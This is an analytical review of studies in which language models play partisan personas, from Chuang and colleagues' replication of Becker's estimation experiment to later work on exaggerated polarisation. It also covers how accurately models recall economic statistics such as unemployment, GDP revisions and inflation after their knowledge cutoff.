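The paper's abstract describes the agents as having "human-like partisan biases". In five of the eight versions, the gap ran in the same direction as the human one, but the largest of these, Vicuna's 5.68, was only about a sixth of the human gap. Vicuna with simple personas and no chain of thought showed no measurable gap. ChatGPT with simple personas produced gaps about two thirds to three quarters the size of the human one, but in the opposite direction.

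Switching from simple to detailed personas moved the gap in the human direction in every comparison, by about 15 points on average. The shift was about 28 points for ChatGPT and about 3 for Vicuna.

The effect of chain of thought is much less clear. Chuang and colleagues write that it made the gap more human-like by 13.64 points on average, but their table implies an increase of only about 1.6. In the version they consider most human-like, ChatGPT with detailed personas, chain of thought reduced the gap from 5.23 to 3.37.

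### Why the direction reversed

The average gap covers the five questions on which Becker's participants showed a partisan difference. Chuang and colleagues also give the gap on each question for ChatGPT with detailed personas and no chain of thought, and for the unmodified ChatGPT that served as the baseline for a later test in which they trained the model on human answers.

| Question | People | ChatGPT with detailed personas | Baseline ChatGPT |
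|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, December 2016 | 23.4 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| Tax revenue as a share of the economy | 12.0 | −7.1 | 12.1 |
| Defence share of federal spending | 37.7 | 25.8 | −78.0 |
| Change in unauthorised Mexican immigrants | 79.8 | 3.2 | −3.5 |
| Change in unemployment under Obama | 13.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

With detailed personas, the average gap of 5.2 comes almost entirely from defence. Without defence, the average would be less than 0.1, because the other four gaps nearly cancel out. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the average, 4.66 to 5.81, mainly reflects variation between runs, not the choice of questions.

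The personas hardly disagreed on immigration, where the human gap was widest. Becker's Democrats and Republicans differed by about 22 percentage points on how much the number of unauthorised Mexican immigrants had changed, while ChatGPT's Democratic and Republican personas differed by less than one point. On taxes, where Republicans usually guess higher, the Democratic personas guessed about a point higher.

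Estimates of defence spending also drive the negative gap in the baseline. Human Democrats put the military's share of each federal dollar nearly 6 cents higher than Republicans did. With detailed personas, ChatGPT's simulated Democrats gave estimates about 4 cents higher than its Republicans, but in the baseline its Republicans' estimates were nearly 12 cents higher.

The model probably linked Republicans with support for the military and so gave a high estimate of military spending when playing them. Among people, the link seems to run the other way, since those who think the military gets too much money tend to overestimate how much it gets. A model can learn from its training text which party favours military spending without learning which party overestimates it. The paper does not test this explanation or explain why the biographies made the gap run in the same direction as it does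 among people.

Chuang and colleagues do not report the gap on each question for the simple personas, so the baseline is the best available guide to those personas' much larger reversal. The set-ups were probably similar, because an appendix caption describes the fine-tuned model as playing simple personas without chain of thought, and the baseline would normally use the same prompts. They were separate runs, however, since the average gap was about −14 for the baseline and −24.91 for the simple personas. For defence to explain the simple personas' whole reversal, ChatGPT would have had to put the military's share about 19 cents higher when playing Republicans than when playing Democrats. That is possible, but other questions may have contributed.

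### Telling the agent what to believe

Chuang and colleagues also tried adding an opinion to the persona, and their appendix lists one for each party on each of the five partisan questions. On unemployment, for example, the prompt told Democratic agents that they believed Obama had done a good job of reducing it, and Republican agents that they believed he had done a poor one. On defence, it told Democratic agents that they believed the military budget was too high, and Republican agents that they believed it was not high enough. None of the prompts gave a figure.

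These opinions widened the partisan gap but did not produce a matching improvement in accuracy after discussion. The paper reports this in one sentence of its conclusion, without giving the size of either effect, and the version published in 2024 omits the test.

The list of opinions also contains what looks like a copying mistake, because the Republican opinion for the immigration question repeats the one about military spending word for word. If the researchers used the prompts as printed, only the Democratic agents received a relevant opinion on immigration, and any effect on that question would have come almost entirely from those agents.

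Even with correct prompts, the test could not show that a model had absorbed a partisan slant in training, because the researchers gave the agents opposing opinions. The agents then gave more divergent numbers, which is evidence that ChatGPT could turn an opinion in the prompt into a slanted estimate. With only a party label, it apparently got the direction wrong on defence.

### Discussion helped mainly on one question

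Becker's human groups became more accurate after seeing their peers' answers. The most successful version with models used ChatGPT with detailed personas and no chain of thought. Its average error fell by 7.59% of the correct figure, compared with 33.16% for people. ChatGPT had less room to improve, since the paper's charts show its average error at roughly 50% to 70%, compared with roughly 80% to 120% for the human groups.

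Almost all of ChatGPT's improvement came from the question about US soldiers killed in Iraq, on which people show no partisan gap. The error on that question fell by about 3,200 deaths, or 71.2% of the correct figure. Across the other seven questions, the agents' error rose by an average of 1.5%. They improved on the donations to John Kerry and the unemployment rate but got worse on the other five, most of all on defence.

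The Iraq question also accounts for more than two thirds of the total human improvement. People's error on deaths fell by 183.2%. Their error on the other seven questions still fell by an average of about 12%.

Becker argued that people's estimates improved because those with good first guesses revised them less. Chuang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the agents. For each agent, they measured how far its answer moved between the first and third rounds, how wrong its first answer was, and how far that first answer was from its peers' average. An agent with an unusual answer is under more pressure to move, whether or not the answer is right, so they used regression to remove the influence of distance from peers on the other two measures. They then calculated the correlation between what was left. A positive correlation means that inaccurate agents tended to revise more than accurate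 ones, even after accounting for distance from peers.

Groups became significantly more accurate only on questions where this correlation was positive. On defence it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so agents with accurate first answers were no more likely to keep them than agents with inaccurate ones. The agents' error on defence grew by 11.5% of the correct figure.

The published comparison lacks a control group of agents who answered three times without seeing anyone else's figures. The appendix describes such a group, but neither results table includes it, so some of the improvement could have come just from asking the model again.

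Asking for chain of thought cut the improvement in ChatGPT's detailed personas from 7.59 points to 1.08. The effect was smaller for the other combinations of model and persona type. Across all four combinations, the table implies an average loss of about 2.8 points, not the 4.63 given in the text. Vicuna did not clearly improve in any version, and its error grew when detailed personas were combined with chain of thought.

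The effect may have been weak partly because every agent in a group ran on the same model. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that discussion helped groups of different models but not groups of identical ones. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the part of the study closest to Becker's, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in the jar shown in each of 14 photographs.

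Seeing the other models' estimates made the answers more accurate, and a short written conversation improved them further. Identical models are likely to make the same mistakes, so they can correct fewer of one another's errors. The 35 agents in Chuang's groups differed only in their biographies and by chance, and those with simple personas differed little except by chance. Counting disks is very different from estimating political statistics, though, and none of the models in the newer study played a partisan.

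### Training models on people's answers

In a separate test, the researchers tried to make ChatGPT more human-like by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. They trained one copy on answers from Becker's Democrats and another on answers from his Republicans, with no biographies. The examples came from the last four questions, on defence, immigration, the change in unemployment and deaths in Iraq. The researchers used 2,747 examples for training and another 381 to check progress during training. Examples from the second and third rounds included the average of the participant's peers, so the models could also learn how people revise their answers.

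On the four training questions, the models' gap changed from −26.68 to 28.53, compared with 43.80 for people. This change is not surprising, since each copy had studied its party's answers to those questions. The first four questions are a better test because neither copy had seen them. On those, the gap rose from 2.20 to 17.87, almost the same as the 17.67 for people. The change in error was also similar, at −14.10 for the models and −12.16 for people.

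These figures exclude many unusable answers. On the held-out questions, 29.94% of the fine-tuned models' answers fell outside the limits for extreme values, compared with 8.64% of people's answers and none of the models' answers before fine-tuning. Many were negative unemployment rates, which are impossible but made up as many as 84.52% of the answers to the unemployment question.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the models confused the question about the unemployment rate with a similarly worded training question about the change in unemployment, to which nearly half the human answers were negative. If so, the models had learned to associate the words "unemployment rate" with negative numbers. A person might misread the question once and make the same mistake, but few people would think that the unemployment rate itself was negative.

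A second reason to doubt the close match with the human gap is that the paper's chart and table differ. Only two of the held-out questions, on the unemployment rate and taxes, count towards the gap. In the chart, the fine-tuned models have a gap of 91.4 on unemployment and −6.6 on taxes, which average 42.4, but the table gives 17.87. The baseline's gap is also 5.9 in the chart but 2.20 in the table. The chart and table do match for people and on the training questions.

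If the chart is right, the fine-tuned models exaggerated the human gap on unemployment about fourfold and reversed it on taxes. If the table is right instead, their average gap matches the human one, but an average of two questions can match even when neither answer resembles what people say. Fine-tuning plainly changed how the models answered, but it is not clear whether they learned something general about partisan estimates.

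### A score that rewards error

Chuang and colleagues rank the versions by a Human Likeness Index, which adds the partisan gap to the reduction in error:

Human Likeness Index = partisan gap + reduction in error.

People score 66.5 on this index, with about half coming from each of its two parts. The best score without fine-tuning is 12.82, from ChatGPT with detailed personas and no chain of thought.

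The index makes some sense for its intended purpose, since a researcher simulating a town meeting needs agents that make human mistakes. But a high score is a bad sign in a model that people consult for facts. A model that answered all eight questions correctly, whichever party it played, would score zero because it would have no gap and no error to reduce. Vicuna with simple personas and no chain of thought also scores close to zero, at −0.63, though it is far from accurate.

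The index also has no upper limit, so a model can score higher than people by exaggerating their biases. On the held-out questions, the fine-tuned ChatGPT scores 31.97 and people score 29.83, even though the researchers had to discard nearly a third of the model's answers. A better index of human-likeness would measure the distance from the human result on each question and penalise models for overshooting.

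### The personas and the missing default answer

The detailed personas add age, occupation, family and political opinions to the simple ones, so it is hard to tell which addition made them more human-like. Chuang and colleagues print ten of the 70 biographies in their appendix. Robert Klein, a retired engineer and Vietnam veteran, believes in a strong national defence. Juan Rodriguez, a construction worker who came from Mexico as a child, wants secure borders, and Charles Matthews, who owns a small business, supports lower taxes. Each of these opinions bears directly on one of the questions.

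The biographies also include both strong supporters of a party and people who only lean towards it, whereas the simple persona is always typical. Researchers would have to add these elements one at a time to find out which matters. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) does this with simulated social networks and identifies the instructions in a persona, beyond its demographic labels, as the main cause of polarisation.

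GPT-4's biographies are also not a sample of American voters. Of the five Republicans in the appendix, one is Black, one Hispanic and one Asian American, and four have university degrees. Real Republicans are much more likely to be white and much less likely to have a degree. These five may not be typical of the full list, but nothing in the method would have made the list representative of voters. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) criticises free-form biographies written by models as lacking validity, but notes that they are the most common kind in large-scale industry use. The gap in this experiment therefore depends partly on how GPT-4 portrays Republicans and partly on how ChatGPT answers as those characters.

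The experiment also has no agents without a persona, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT's default answer was closer to the Democratic or the Republican one, or whether that answer was correct. A small gap between the personas does not settle either question, since both personas could be badly wrong in the same direction.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, though a rerun would be cheap. Newer models may recall the official figure better, which would narrow the gap if they gave that figure in every role, but they may also imitate partisans better, which would widen it. Researchers have updated other persona studies. For example, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) now includes results from Claude Opus 5.5 as well as the older GPT-4o. Its 1,052 simulated participants answered survey and personality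 questions and played economic games, but they did not take Becker's test.

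## Do simulated partisans resemble real voters or exaggerate them?

Most of Chuang and colleagues' personas disagreed less than real partisans do, or disagreed in the wrong direction. Newer studies of opinions, by contrast, tend to find that simulated Democrats and Republicans disagree more than real ones and that members of the same simulated party are too alike. But these studies mostly measure what a persona supports or opposes. Some measure its views of the other party, and very few include questions with correct answers. A model that exaggerates Republican opposition to climate policy may not exaggerate how badly Republicans misjudge the unemployment rate.

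### Opinions

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared people's answers to three US surveys with the answers language models gave when prompted to play the same respondents. The surveys covered subjects such as taxes, climate policy, abortion and federal spending. Each prompt gave the respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The study tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, on all three surveys and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on one.

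The table gives each result as a multiple of the human value, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the parties' average answers | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 |

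The share of variance that party explains measures how much of the variation in people's answers goes with their party. A ratio of 7.56 reflects both a wider gap between the parties and a narrower spread within each, so it does not mean that the simulated parties were 7.56 times as far apart. For example, if two real parties of equal size differ by 1 point on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each, party explains 10% of the variance. If the gap widens to 2.23 points and the standard deviation shrinks to 41% of its size, as happened with GPT-6.1-Sol, party explains about 77%. Someone who knew only a simulated voter's party could then predict most of that voter's opinions, which is far from true of the real voters in this example.

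Bang and colleagues conclude that scale does not reduce the exaggeration, since GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the most extreme on every measure. Three models are limited evidence for a conclusion about scale, and they were not all tested in quite the same way. GPT-6.1-Sol answered each persona's whole questionnaire at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another. The results do show that a strong recent model can exaggerate partisans badly.

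Models can also be less accurate about one party than the other. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 people had answered two questions about vaccines in the 2022 General Social Survey. The models were given six facts about each person, including party. On the question of whether vaccines are safe, answered on a five-point scale, every model's average error for Democrats was about 0.6 points. For Republicans, it was 0.86 with GPT-5.4-mini, 1.23 with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

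Claude's errors look like caricature because it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. But GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, and it too was less accurate for Republicans, so a larger error for one party does not prove that a model exaggerates that party's views. On the other question, about confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, errors differed less between groups. All three models underestimated the share of people in the most confident category.

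The six facts about each person contained more information than the language models used. Huang and Lee fitted a conventional statistical model with the same facts and tested it on people it had not been fitted to. Its average error was smaller than the language models' in five of the six comparisons and about the same in the sixth.

Simulated voters' social circles show a similar distortion. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B overstated how much contact Democratic voters have with Democrats and understated how much Republican voters have with them. Larger models made much the same errors.

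### Why a party label might exaggerate

One explanation for the exaggeration is that a model given a party label answers as a typical member of that party instead of reflecting the full range of its members. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support some policy. A faithful simulation would reproduce those percentages among its Republican and Democratic personas. A model that gives every persona its party's most common answer will have all the Republicans support the policy and none of the Democrats. This widens the gap between the parties from 20 points to 100 and removes all disagreement within each party.

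*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related mechanism from psychology. People who judge a group tend to give too much weight to whatever distinguishes it, even if it is rare. Red hair seems typical of the Irish, although only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, because less than 2% of people worldwide do. By the same logic, an extreme answer that only 10% of Republicans give will seem very Republican if 1% of Democrats give it. A model that relies on such answers will exaggerate the difference between the parties even more than one that picks each party's most common answer.

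Neither version explains all the results. Huang and Lee found that moving party to the start of the profile made GPT-5.4-mini and Claude more accurate about individuals on the oversight question. If emphasising party always produced caricature, both models should have become less accurate.

### Perceptions of the parties

Jeoung and colleagues tested their account on models' estimates of the parties' positions rather than on models' answers as simulated party members. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, to place each party on the scale for ten policy questions from the American National Election Study. They compared these placements with where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves and where human respondents placed the parties.

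The models overstated Republican positions and understated Democratic ones. This does not mean that they made Democrats look moderate. Higher numbers stood for more conservative positions, so the models placed Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left. A number called gamma measures the exaggeration:

predicted Republican average = actual Republican average + gamma × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average).

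A gamma of zero means the prediction is correct. Human guessers averaged 0.44, and the models averaged between 0.59 and 1.66, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If Republicans actually averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, human guessers would put Republicans at about 4.9, GPT-4 at 5.4 and Gemini Pro at 6.2. These averages are rough because gamma varied widely across questions.

Part of the apparent exaggeration may also come from the wording. The survey asked voters about themselves but asked the models about "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", which could mean its politicians. If politicians hold stronger views than their voters, a correct answer about the politicians would count as exaggerated. Comparing the models with human guessers is fairer, since both answered the same question.

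People's stereotypes of the other party can be less accurate than a model's portrayal of it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) surveyed 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about environmentally friendly shopping and had them guess the other side's answers. Democrats badly underestimated Republicans' support for it. A chatbot playing a Republican was more extreme than real Republicans, but it reflected their views far more accurately than Democrats' beliefs did.

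In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), Kang, Moon and colleagues found that some models simulate partisans who are less hostile to the other party than real ones. They used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. They measured hostility as the gap between how a party's own members rate it and how its opponents do. Among people, the gap was about 1.6 points for each party. When the researchers gave five base models, which had not been through post-training, a list of demographic facts that included party, the gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.69, less than half as large as among people.

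GPT-4o, an assistant model, came closer with a more elaborate persona. Its gaps were 1.26 for Democrats and 1.49 for Republicans, but its answers varied less than people's did. Kang and colleagues also report Cohen's *d*, which divides a gap by the spread of the answers. For Democrats, *d* was 2.2 among people and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Dividing each gap by its *d* gives a spread of about 0.74 points for people and 0.35 for GPT-4o. So GPT-4o understated the hostility gap in points but overstated it relative to the spread.

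A party label alone evidently does not make every model exaggerate. Post-training may strengthen the label's effect, but the experiment cannot establish this because GPT-4o differed from the base models in both persona and training.

### Do richer personas help?

Kang and colleagues addressed this by giving the base models longer life stories. The models wrote the stories by answering up to ten open-ended interview questions, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. With these stories, the hostility gap of one model, Mixtral-8x22B, rose from 0.69 to 1.26 for Democrats and from 0.59 to 1.32 for Republicans.

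On a separate survey about how partisans think the other side sees them, longer stories brought another model's answers closer to those of real people. Rejecting contradictions cut the remaining gap by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones.

These models had started with too little hostility, so a remedy that widened the gap improved them. It might not help a model that already exaggerates. A model that writes a biography can also add its own stereotypes. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tested personas with varying amounts of model-written detail on US elections and opinion surveys. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews such failures, bias grew with the amount of this detail.

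Using details from real people avoids that problem but has improved accuracy only slightly. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it answer new questions as that person. Across 19 studies, most of them not about politics, these "digital twins" scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. Personas with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a prompt with no personal information scored 0.734.

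The extra information did help the model tell people apart. The correlation between simulated and real answers rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197, which is still weak. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, also found no clear overall gain from personas on US survey data, and in many cases personas made the simulated answers less accurate.

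Researchers can vary a model's answers by making it choose words more randomly or telling it that real people hold mixed views, but Bang and colleagues found that such measures mainly made each persona inconsistent. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8.1% of the time. Qwen personas given such measures, including backstories, switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. Real Democrats differ from one another because each has fairly stable opinions, which random answers do not reproduce.

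Bang and colleagues therefore gave each persona lasting ways to depart from its party. A prompt might describe a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative than most like-minded people on climate policy. The researchers drew these traits at random, then adjusted the answers to match the real survey's totals for each party. When they compared methods at 90% of human consistency, theirs best reproduced the correlations between people's opinions for both open models on all three surveys, though not as closely as two samples of real people match each other. On GPT-6.1-Sol, telling the model that people hold mixed views worked better under the same adjustment.

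The adjustment corrects each party's average by copying it from a survey of real people. The method can therefore produce realistic variety around a known partisan gap, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of an unknown one.

Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways to reduce stereotyping: warning the models about it, asking them for reasons, and having them revise their first answers. On the policy questions, each method cut GPT-4's score on an index of stereotyping from 115 to between 25 and 33. Jeoung and colleagues write that models consistently scored highest without such prompts, but in their table the warning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 10.8 to 16.9. That model had started below the value for real partisans, 17.8, so it had little exaggeration to remove.

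### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want, is one possible source of partisan gaps. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same without a persona by repeating four earlier experiments with ten models. The experiments varied what participants read before giving their opinions on subjects such as an energy law, fracking, the DREAM Act and tax cuts. In the energy experiment, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position.

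The models' answers did not change across these conditions in the way people's had. Many models often declined to answer, so only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons between a model and an experiment had enough data. Only three of the 22 showed a statistically significant positive correlation with the human results, and none of those correlations was strong. Asking the models for reasons produced more answers but did not make them match the human results more closely.

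This is some evidence that models do not show human-like motivated reasoning by default. It is weaker evidence about simulated partisans, because a model with no persona has no assigned party to favor. Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles, including party, for the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, but the correlations with human results stayed low. This was one of four experiments, and it measured support for technologies rather than beliefs about statistics.

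### Checkable facts

Simulated people often do better than real people on questions that have correct answers. In two of Peng and colleagues' studies that included such questions, the digital twins tended to answer perfectly when the real people did not. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulated retirement survey, where one question asked how much money would be in an account after two years. Personas with only demographic details gave the correct answer, €2,420, almost every time. Adding a person's other survey answers produced a few human mistakes, such as forgetting compound interest, but far fewer than real people made. However, calculating interest is a different task from recalling a political statistic.

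*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, by Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), is the study that comes closest to testing partisan facts. They gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people, then asked how much each person would believe statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. Two thirds of the statements were false. On a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement), people averaged 2.25. The six models that reason before answering averaged 1.45, and the other six averaged 2.55.

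Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at spotting false statements. If so, the models' own knowledge influenced the answers they gave as personas. But the averages combine true and false statements, so a general tendency to disagree could produce the same results. The study also does not report results by party, so it cannot show whether simulated Republicans and Democrats believed different falsehoods.

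### What this implies for numerical estimates

Nobody appears to have put questions like Becker's to recent models, so any prediction has to be inferred from research on other questions. On the stereotype account, each party's personas should cluster around a typical partisan figure, and the two clusters should be too far apart. If models cannot ignore the official figure, all personas should cluster around that instead, which would narrow the gap. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found that knowledge the persona should lack similarly leaked into product ratings, even when the prompt said that the persona had never heard of the item.

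The two forces pull the gap in opposite directions, but both reduce variety within a party, so too little variety is a safer prediction than a gap that is too large or too small. Low variety can also make a small gap look large when the gap is measured in standard deviations, as in Cohen's *d*. Suppose that real Democrats estimate unemployment at 6% on average and real Republicans at 8%, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each party, while the personas average 4.7% and 5.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The simulated gap is a quarter of the human one in percentage points, but *d* is 1.7 instead of 0.7. A researcher who reported only *d* would conclude that the model exaggerates partisanship, and one who reported only the percentage-point gap would conclude that the model understates it.

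The direction of the gap between the parties' estimates is harder to predict. If models infer a party's estimates from its opinions, as ChatGPT may have done on defence, they should get the direction right more often on immigration, where the party that worries more about illegal immigration also tends to guess higher. On defence, a stronger stereotype would make the model's answers less like people's, because it would widen a gap that was already in the opposite direction from theirs.

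## How accurately do models state these statistics in their own voice?

When models answer without a partisan persona, as they usually do, their accuracy depends on the kind of figure. They can recall steady, widely reported statistics such as the unemployment rate almost exactly. They do much worse on figures that change sharply from quarter to quarter, and a model told to give a number will supply one even for a month after its training data end. Web search corrects many of these mistakes once an agency has published the official figure. Nearly all of this evidence concerns unemployment, inflation and economic growth, so it is a weaker guide to answers about immigration, taxes and defence.

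### Steady series and volatile ones

The most detailed test of recall comes from Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board and a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Total Recall?*, they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for four US statistics for every quarter since the 1940s: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the previous year, GDP growth after inflation, and growth in industrial production (the output of factories, mines and utilities). The two growth figures were annualised, meaning they show how much the total would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

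The model had no internet access. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. They told the model to reason step by step, give the fully revised figure, and estimate if it was unsure. They also asked for a single number, because earlier prompts had often produced ranges or no answer.

The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for selected decades, measured as root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors extra weight.

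| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

An error of 0.07 points on an unemployment rate of 4.7% is a normalised error of about 1.5%. In Becker's study, Democrats' and Republicans' answers for the December 2016 rate differed by 23.4% of the correct value. A model that recalls the rate this accurately cannot have a slant that large in its default answer, at least when the question plainly asks for the official rate.

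The 1.07-point error for quarterly GDP growth is large enough to make a stalled economy look as if it were growing at 1%. Claude tracked booms and recessions well but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings in GDP growth and almost all of those in industrial production. Crane and colleagues also found that its GDP growth estimates for the period since the 1980s were about 0.3 points too high on average.

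Errors were larger for earlier decades. The model may have known less about them, but the economy was also more volatile then, and a model that gave roughly the average of several neighbouring quarters would make bigger mistakes in volatile times. To look for such smoothing, the researchers told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter's growth. The simplest analysis showed no relationship, but one appeared when they controlled for current growth, past growth and professional forecasts. They call this preliminary evidence. If the model does smooth its estimates, its figure for growth in a president's last quarter may be slightly influenced by growth in his successor's first.

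Anthropic released this version of Claude in June 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Even at the time, results varied with the model or the prompt. Crane and colleagues note that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu measured higher accuracy. No one appears to have published a repeat of the full test with a 2026 model. Newer models probably recall these series at least as well, but that is a guess based on their general progress.

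### How a first release and its revision become one number

Some of the errors on GDP came from mixing data vintages, because a model's training text contains several figures for the same quarter.

Suppose the first release puts growth at 2.0% and a later revision raises it to 3.0%. News stories from the week of the release contain 2.0%, while databases and economic histories written years later contain 3.0%. In much of this text, the figure is not labeled as initial or revised, so training makes both numbers likely continuations of the same sentence. Asking for "the revised figure" only partly separates them.

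To measure the mixture, Crane and colleagues compared Claude's estimates for 1980 to 2019 with both published versions. They looked for the weighted average of the two that came closest to the model's answers. When the prompt asked for revised growth, the best weights were about 41% on the first release and 59% on the revised figure. In the example, that gives

0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0 = 2.6%.

Asking for the first release instead changed the weights to about 66% and 34%, which gives 2.3%. The statisticians published neither 2.3% nor 2.6%.

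These weights come from averages of ten answers, so they don't show what individual answers look like. All ten might have been close to 2.6%, or four might have been 2.0% and six 3.0%. In the second case, each answer would match a published figure, and most would match the revised 3.0%. Blending also explains only part of the problem, since the best mixture still missed the model's estimates by about 1.4 points.

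Claude's estimates were closer to the first releases of the 2010s than to the revised figures, with a typical error of 0.55 points instead of 1.07. Crane and colleagues suggest that online news may explain the difference, because it concentrates on first releases. The choice between first and revised figures hardly matters for the unemployment rate, but it does for GDP growth and monthly job counts, where the first release that politicians argued about may differ considerably from the current figure.

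### Percentage changes and other calculated figures

A model may state two figures almost correctly and still give an inaccurate percentage change between them. Unemployment fell from 7.8% to 4.7% under Obama, a drop of 39.7%. If the model is off by a tenth of a point on each rate, in opposite directions, its answer could be 37.7% or 41.8%.

The problem grows when the model recalls the starting figures less reliably. If its figures for Pew's two totals of unauthorised Mexican immigrants were each off by 5%, in opposite directions, it could calculate a fall of 14% or 29% instead of 22%. Two small errors could therefore make a model look biased in either direction on Becker's immigration question.

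Arithmetic errors seem to be a smaller risk. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recomputed 652 calculations that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written out while estimating economic indicators, and 93.4% of the model's results matched theirs to within 2%.

A model can do the arithmetic correctly and still get a wrong answer because it chose the wrong calculation. In one printed example, GPT-5 estimated the level of GDP in the second quarter of 2026 by applying annualised growth of 1.3% to the first-quarter level of $24,066 billion, which gave about $24,379 billion. This added a whole year's growth to a single quarter. One quarter of growth at that annual rate would bring the total to only about $24,144 billion. The model then lowered its figure to $24,050 billion, saying it would "shave modestly" because the economic news was mixed. That final estimate is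 slightly below the first-quarter level, so it implies a small decline even though the model had assumed growth.

Such adjustments were common. Zhao and colleagues examined 604 explanations that contained both a checked calculation and a final estimate, and found that the two differed in 69.5% of them. A forecaster has good reasons to depart from a formula, but none of them apply to a percentage change between two published figures. For that, the safest approach is to ask the model for both figures and the formula, then check them.

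### Figures near and after the knowledge cutoff

Claude Sonnet 3.5's errors roughly doubled for most of the four series over the year of data before its April 2024 knowledge cutoff. Crane and colleagues suggest that this happened because text about the most recent months was still scarce when Anthropic trained the model. News stories mention a statistic on the day of its release, but books and academic papers that discuss it appear months or years later.

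When the researchers asked for figures up to 2027, the model gave estimates that smoothly continued the last trend it had learned. Its written reasoning made clear that these were forecasts, but someone who saw only the final number could easily mistake it for a published statistic.

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), economists at the San Francisco Fed and two universities, tested such answers against events as they happened. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. The model had no internet access and, according to the cutoff date the researchers used, no training data from after April 2023. They also asked it to "forecast" inflation for earlier months, back to January 2019, although it may have reproduced many of those figures from its training data.

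For months before the cutoff, GPT-4 Turbo's mean squared error was 2.2 times that of the Cleveland Fed's daily estimates. In the real-time period, it was 7.3 times the Cleveland Fed's. The model got the direction of the monthly change wrong 54% of the time in the real-time period, compared with 24% before the cutoff.

Alam and colleagues conclude that the model's real-time predictions of inflation were largely inaccurate and stale. The evidence for staleness is stronger. The forecasts for the coming year started at about the same level and followed nearly parallel paths, whichever month the model made them in. But the model's typical error for the current month was smaller in the real-time period, at about 0.28 percentage points compared with 0.47 earlier, because inflation had become much steadier. The predictions were good enough to give a rough idea of inflation, but no better than chance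 at showing whether it was rising or falling.

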